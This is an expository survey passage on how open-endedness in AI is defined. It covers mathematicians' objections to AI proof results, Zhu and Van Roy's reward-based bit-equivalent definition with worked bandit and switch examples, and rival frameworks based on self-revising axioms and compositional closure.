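The Fields medallists object to treating solved problems as the measure of success. In their declaration, they call solving problems only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. Normally, other mathematicians discuss and simplify a new proof until a student can learn it from a textbook. After decades or centuries, a few ideas reach the whole population. The medallists fear that a flood of "true/false" statements will interrupt this process.

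In the terms of the 2024 definition, the medallists are arguing about the loss function. An observer who predicts only whether AI will settle the next famous conjecture may already do well without having learned any mathematics. The medallists care about methods and ideas, which are much harder to predict. The proof checker does not assess these, so the AI is rewarded by a different standard from the one the medallists use to judge it.

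Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that understanding is relative and partly a luxury. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. This is a good argument for using machine-made theorems, but it doesn't help Hughes and colleagues, because people can use a theorem without learning anything from its proof. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan questions whether AI will remain good only at proving. If it becomes equally good at explaining, people may be able to keep up for longer.

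### Problems that people had named

People had already named the end state of most of these achievements. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded that conjecture as a step towards a still more famous problem. Two companies are unlikely to prove the same theorem on the same day unless both were aiming at it.

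People specified the questions in advance, but not always the answers. OpenAI's solution to a problem that Aaronson helped pose in 2007 was the opposite of what most experts expected. Even so, the search could stop once it settled the question either way.

This weakens the claim that open-endedness is essential, if the claim means that AI can't outdo people while pursuing fixed targets. AI has repeatedly done so in mathematics. Hughes and colleagues' definition permits fixed targets, so they could still call a long series of proofs open-ended, but the series would then depend on people to supply the problems.

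A later version of the argument takes account of this. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), Hughes said in a talk that AI should define problems as well as solve them. Open-endedness may be essential for that, or for continuing once the famous problems run out, but the mathematics of 2026 mostly does not test whether it is.

A fixed target can still lead to new concepts, such as the construction that Moshkovitz found alien. *Beyond Fixed Representations* proposes two conditions for a concept to enlarge what people or machines can do. The concept must save more across a family of problems than its definition adds, and it must let them solve at least one problem they couldn't solve before. Suppose three proofs take 100 pages each, and a concept that takes 30 pages to define shortens each to 60. The total falls from 300 pages to 210, so the concept meets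 the first condition. A checker that examines one proof can't detect such savings, because they depend on later proofs.

### Which people?

"Human observer" can mean many different people, and an expert in one field is a layperson in another. The experts who wrote the exposition could follow the Aaronson–Ambainis proof before Aaronson could, and he expects never to understand most of OpenAI's results in other fields.

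Users may need only a result they can rely on. Developers see things nobody else does, such as failed attempts, and decide what others see. OpenAI released its 372 results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included distinguished mathematicians. The public mostly hears about results second-hand, and what it hears is sometimes wrong. Sheth and colleagues want developers to consult the public before deploying open-ended AI, because the public shares the risks.

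Hughes and colleagues allow groups such as companies and governments to be observers, but they don't explain how to combine members' predictions. The choice of method can determine whether a group counts as learning. Suppose 100 people each start with an error of 1, and three of them halve it by studying a new proof. The group's average error falls to 0.985, which counts as learning because the definition sets no minimum improvement. The median error stays at 1. If the average is used, humanity could keep learning from a superhuman AI as long as a few specialists kept up. It would then matter for safety whether those specialists worked for the developer and whether anyone had to listen to them.

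### Where the target lies

Superhuman AI has no end state by definition, but the end state of each of these mathematical searches was a proof or a refutation. The proof checker is a fixed scoring rule, and it guides a system whenever developers use its results to train a model or choose among attempts. Mathematicians posed most of the problems, and the companies decided which ones to work on and what to reward.

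Human understanding is a different standard, and Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games paper suggests that it had little influence on how OpenAI's system wrote. Critics who say a target always remains can therefore point to the list of problems and the checker, but not to the people trying to learn from the results. If developers adopted Hughes and colleagues' safety requirement, human understanding would become part of the target too, and somebody would have to decide whose understanding counts.

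## The 2026 definition that replaces the observer with a reward

An agent can produce novel and learnable results forever without getting better at anything. Suppose a delivery robot tosses a coin every night and parks one space to the left or right of its previous spot, on an endless street where every space is equally good. This random walk meets the 2024 definition for anyone who tries to predict the robot's parking spots, but the robot never learns anything useful. Zhu and Van Roy object to the earlier definitions on these grounds, and in June 2026 they proposed one that replaces the observer with a reward.

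This definition has an explicit target, the reward, and also requires learning that never ends. If a fixed target always brought learning to an end, nothing could meet the definition.

### The least an agent needs to know

Zhu and Van Roy consider an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent doesn't know each action's average reward, but the averages stay the same, so it can learn from experience.

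The "bit-equivalent" of a reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that much on average:

$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here ρ is the reward, θ is the unknown facts about the environment, and r̄ is the average payoff of action A. I(θ; A) is the amount you could learn about those facts by seeing which action the agent chose. An agent that chooses at random scores zero, because its choice reveals nothing about θ.

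Suppose a prize of 1 is behind one of two doors, with equal chances. An agent can earn 0.5 on average by guessing, which takes no information. To earn 1 every time, it needs one bit to identify the correct door. To earn 0.75 on average, it must be correct three times in four, which takes about 0.19 bits. If the designer already knows that the prize is always behind the left door, the agent needs no information, however large the prize.

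An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward fast enough that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_{\rho_t}\ \ge\ cT$$

for some positive number c and every large T, where ρ_t is the agent's expected reward at step t. In words, the average bit-equivalent of its rewards has to grow in proportion to time. A noisy television fails this test because no amount of information about its pictures earns a higher reward.

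### Why more buttons aren't enough

If the agent has eight buttons to choose from, three bits are enough to name any of them, so no reward it can earn requires more than three bits. In general, the bit-equivalent can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so an environment with finitely many actions is never open-ended.

This holds even if the environment supplies unlimited information. Suppose each button gives a fixed reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A single press then reveals infinitely many decimal places, but the agent only needs to know which button gives the largest reward.

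The same limit would apply to Go if we treated each complete strategy, which specifies a move for every position, as one action. There are finitely many such strategies, so only a finite amount of information could improve AlphaGo's play, although that amount is far too large for the limit to matter in practice.

Infinitely many buttons don't help either if their payoffs are unrelated. After a million presses, the agent has tried at most a million buttons, and on average it can't do better than the best of these. Naming one button in a million takes about 20 bits, and naming one in two million takes only one more, so the bit-equivalent can grow only logarithmically with the number of presses. Finding thousands of good buttons doesn't change this, because the agent can press only one at a time.

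Noise can slow learning in a similar way. To gain one bit by halving the error in an average, the agent needs four times as many tries. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an environment also fails the definition if it has a fixed number of unknown quantities and each reward is their sum plus bell-shaped noise.

### Switches that never run out

Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example lets the agent combine its discoveries. You can picture it as an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that never changes. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus noise. The values follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so about 16% are positive.

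Turning on an unknown switch costs 1 on average. But if the agent knows a switch's sign, it can turn the switch on when the value is positive and leave it off otherwise. Its average gain per known switch is then

$$\varphi(1)-\Phi(-1)\approx 0.242-0.159=0.083,$$

where φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve at 1 and Φ(−1) is the area under it below −1.

To earn 10 this way, the agent needs to know the signs of about 120 switches, about 19 of which will be positive. Each sign carries about 0.63 bits, less than one bit because most are negative, so 120 signs carry about 76 bits. This is only an upper bound on the bit-equivalent of 10, because another scheme might need fewer bits. For example, an agent that turned on only the switches worth more than 1 would have to choose from about 320 switches to earn 10, but it would need only about 50 bits to know which ones to turn on.

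Zhu and Van Roy also prove a lower bound. If an agent has I nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and turns on x switches on average, its expected reward is at most

$$\sqrt{2Ix}-x.$$

This is largest when x is half of I, and the reward is then also half of I. So every unit of reward requires at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, and a reward of 10 requires at least about 29 bits.

Any agent whose reward grows steadily therefore needs steadily more information. Without noise, a simple method achieves this growth. At each step the agent turns on every positive switch it has found, plus one untested switch, and works out the new switch's value from the change in its reward. After t tests, its expected reward at the next step is about 0.083t − 1. The table compares the bit-equivalents of the rewards an agent can reach in three environments.

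| Environment | After 1,000 tries | After 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Eight buttons | at most 3 bits | at most 3 bits |
| Endless unrelated buttons | at most 10 bits | at most 20 bits |
| Endless switches, no noise | at least 237 bits | at least 240,000 bits |

### How an agent can keep learning

With noise, the agent has to try switches repeatedly and decide which ones are worth the effort. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a random guess for each unknown value from the agent's current beliefs, then takes the action that would be best if those guesses were right.

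This method fails on the endless switches. About 16% of the guesses for the infinitely many untried switches are positive, so the agent would have to turn on infinitely many at once. If it considers only the first thousand untried switches, it turns on about 159 of them and loses about 159 on average. Raising the limit increases the loss.

A fixed limit avoids ruin but stops the learning. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions, so the bit-equivalent cannot exceed 100 bits.

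Zhu and Van Roy solve this by raising the limit gradually. They divide time into stages, each twice as long as the last, and let the agent consider a number of switches proportional to the length of the stage. The schedule in their proof allows very few switches. At one for every 20,000 steps, for example, a stage of about a million steps allows 52 switches and the next stage allows 104. They prove that the agent's total reward then grows with the square of time, which is fast enough to meet the definition, and that no agent can make the average bit-equivalent grow faster than linearly.

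The growing sets of switches resemble the sequences of goal spaces in the 2023 definition, but here the designer has to supply the schedule. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that this could make the method fragile in practice.

An agent can sometimes choose its own intermediate targets. In *Exploration Unbound*, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) tested such an agent on guessing the first two digits of π. The agent worked on one digit at a time and needed at most 20 tries, while Thompson sampling guessed both digits together and needed up to 90.

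### A fixed reward with no end

The switches are a counterexample to the claim that a fixed scoring rule must eventually end learning. The rule for adding up the values never changes, and it guides everything the agent does. But no action is best, because the agent can always do better by finding another positive switch.

An environment can be open-ended even if its rewards have an upper limit. Zhu and Van Roy show this with a second version of their environment, which uses an S-shaped curve to squeeze the total reward into the range from 0 to 1. Without noise, an agent that tests one switch per step falls short of 1 by a gap that shrinks at least as fast as halving every 12 steps or so. Their lower bound on the information needed rises by 2 bits each time the gap halves, so the environment is open-ended.

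In this second version, however, learning continues long after it is worthwhile. An agent that improves from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains less than a thousandth, but later halvings of the gap to 1 count as much as early ones. The robot in the 2023 paper approached its top speed in much the same way, and Sigaud and colleagues wanted to exclude that case as trivial.

Even the first version is dull, because learning the value of switch 4,001 is the same kind of achievement as learning the value of switch 4,000. A demanding observer would call the whole process counting. The definition excludes the robot that parks at random, since its reward never improves, but it doesn't require the agent's discoveries to be interesting.

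### Who sets the reward and the prior?

Arumugam and colleagues illustrate endless learning with a student who wants to know the digits of π. Each day the student may hand in any number of digits to a teacher, who pays if they are all correct and charges a fine if they aren't. Both amounts rise with the number of digits. Arumugam and colleagues prove that in a similar game with unlimited payments, the best player never stops trying for new digits but doesn't try for them every time. The learning never ends even though the teacher's rule stays fixed, but the teacher still decided that digits of π were worth paying for.

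The same switches can count as open-ended under one reward but not under another. If the reward counted only the first 100 switches, the agent would never need more than 100 bits. If the reward were 1 whatever the agent did, the agent wouldn't need any bits.

For a chatbot, the reward might be a user's rating of its answers. Arumugam and colleagues argue that capping such a reward means assuming a known limit to human satisfaction. If there is no such limit, a chatbot could keep learning indefinitely, but it would still be learning to meet its users' standards.

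The definition also depends on a prior, the probabilities that describe the agent designer's beliefs about the environment before the agent starts. For example, a student who already knows a formula for π can calculate the digits, so they have nothing to learn from the teacher.

The prior can also settle whether a computer simulation is open-ended. Suppose a program calculates every switch's value from a 64-bit random seed, and the designer knows the program but not the seed. Then 64 bits are enough to determine all the values, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed 64 bits and the environment isn't open-ended. An agent that couldn't work out the seed would find the switches as hard to learn as before, but the definition ignores limits on computing power. (An ideal predictor runs out of surprise at a deterministic system for the same reason.)

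The new definition keeps part of the observer's role. The prior replaces the observer's knowledge, and the reward replaces the loss function. The main difference is that the reward steers the agent, whereas the observer in the 2024 definition only watches. Critics are right that somebody's standard determines what counts as learning, but it doesn't follow that the agent is heading for a particular set of switches.

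Zhu and Van Roy's definition covers only bandit problems, in which actions don't change the environment. They leave environments that change, or whose state depends on the agent's past actions, to future work.

### Replacing the framework

Other researchers doubt that a fixed reward can be enough. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with a fixed purpose must eventually stop improving. They assume that more experience never worsens its performance and that performance has an upper limit, so performance has to level off.

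This argument doesn't apply to the original switches because their rewards have no limit. The squeezed version meets both assumptions, and its reward levels off near 1, but the agent needs more and more information to get closer to 1. Performance can therefore level off while there is still plenty to learn. Hegelich and colleagues could reply that learning about another switch only refines what the agent already knows, and that they require new concepts.

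They propose a system that replaces its own language, axioms and purposes when it has nearly exhausted them. The proposal relies on a theorem by Gödel, which Rosser later strengthened. If a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a program can list them all, some statements can't be proved or refuted from them. The system can adopt one of these statements as a new axiom, but the enlarged set also leaves some statements undecided, so the system can always add another axiom.

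A program could keep adding undecidable statements forever, but there may be little point in doing so, because it would be much like counting. Hegelich and colleagues concede that successive frameworks need not differ "in any way a reader would call progress".

The 2026 definition therefore also requires the history of frameworks to keep gaining information that no fixed program could have generated. This excludes the program that adds statements by a fixed rule. But a program could instead toss a coin at each step to decide whether to add a statement or its negation, since either is consistent with the existing axioms. Each toss would add about one bit that nobody could have calculated in advance, so the weaker of the condition's two forms has the same flaw as the noisy television, in that random noise can satisfy it.

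The system therefore needs a criterion for choosing between possible frameworks. Hegelich and colleagues say this criterion has to come before experience, because the system can't evaluate experience without one. They also build in a standing instruction to construct a new framework whenever the current one is nearly exhausted. The designer has to write this instruction and decide what counts as nearly exhausted.

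Hegelich and colleagues use the term "proxy teleology" for present-day AI that gets its goals from people, and they want systems that can revise their own purposes, which would reduce the designer's control over particular goals. But their proof that the sequence of frameworks never ends assumes that the standing instruction applies at every stage, and a system that could delete the instruction might stop.

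### Judging a system by its parts

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, define open-endedness by a system's internal structure. The system has a small set of building blocks, such as comparing two items or retrieving a memory, and rules for combining them, such as repetition. Its "closure" is everything it could build from these. They call a system open-ended if a minimal set of blocks and rules gives it an unlimited closure to search.

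The 2026 paper criticises the 2024 definition for measuring only outcomes, and proposes that a discovery is interesting if it expands the system's own closure. This seems to remove the outside judge. But one of the paper's examples is the set of natural numbers, which you can build from 0 and a rule for adding 1, so counting would be open-ended if an infinite closure were enough.

Momennejad and Raileanu see this problem and require the closure to be "useful" and to cover the "relevant" tasks, but somebody then has to decide what is useful and which tasks are relevant. Their method for finding the building blocks looks for the smallest set that can reproduce the successful solutions in the training data, so somebody, or some checking procedure, must also first decide which solutions succeeded.

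The internal standard of interest also excludes clever new combinations of old blocks. A closure already contains everything the system could build, so these combinations don't expand it. For example, if a system can add and repeat, multiplication is already in its closure, even if the system takes years to discover it. Momennejad and Raileanu want new combinations to count as interesting too, but that requires a different measure, such as how much a combination shortens later solutions.

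Looking inside a system can still reveal whether it reuses what it has learned, which its output may not show. Momennejad and Raileanu describe an experiment on a language model that was planning a route between cities. Researchers extracted the model's internal patterns for operations such as finding the nearest city, then added them while it worked on other tasks, such as competition mathematics. The model's answers reliably showed the added operations. This is good evidence that reusable blocks exist, but it doesn't show which ones are worth having.

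*A Matter of Time* (2026) uses another structural test, called syntactic open-endedness. A system passes if it keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed, finite description of it could generate. The test can apply to a system's states, rules, context or visible traits, but researchers still have to choose in advance which of these to track. *TerraLingua* raises this difficulty about most definitions, much as Stepney and Hickinbotham did about measures of open-endedness.
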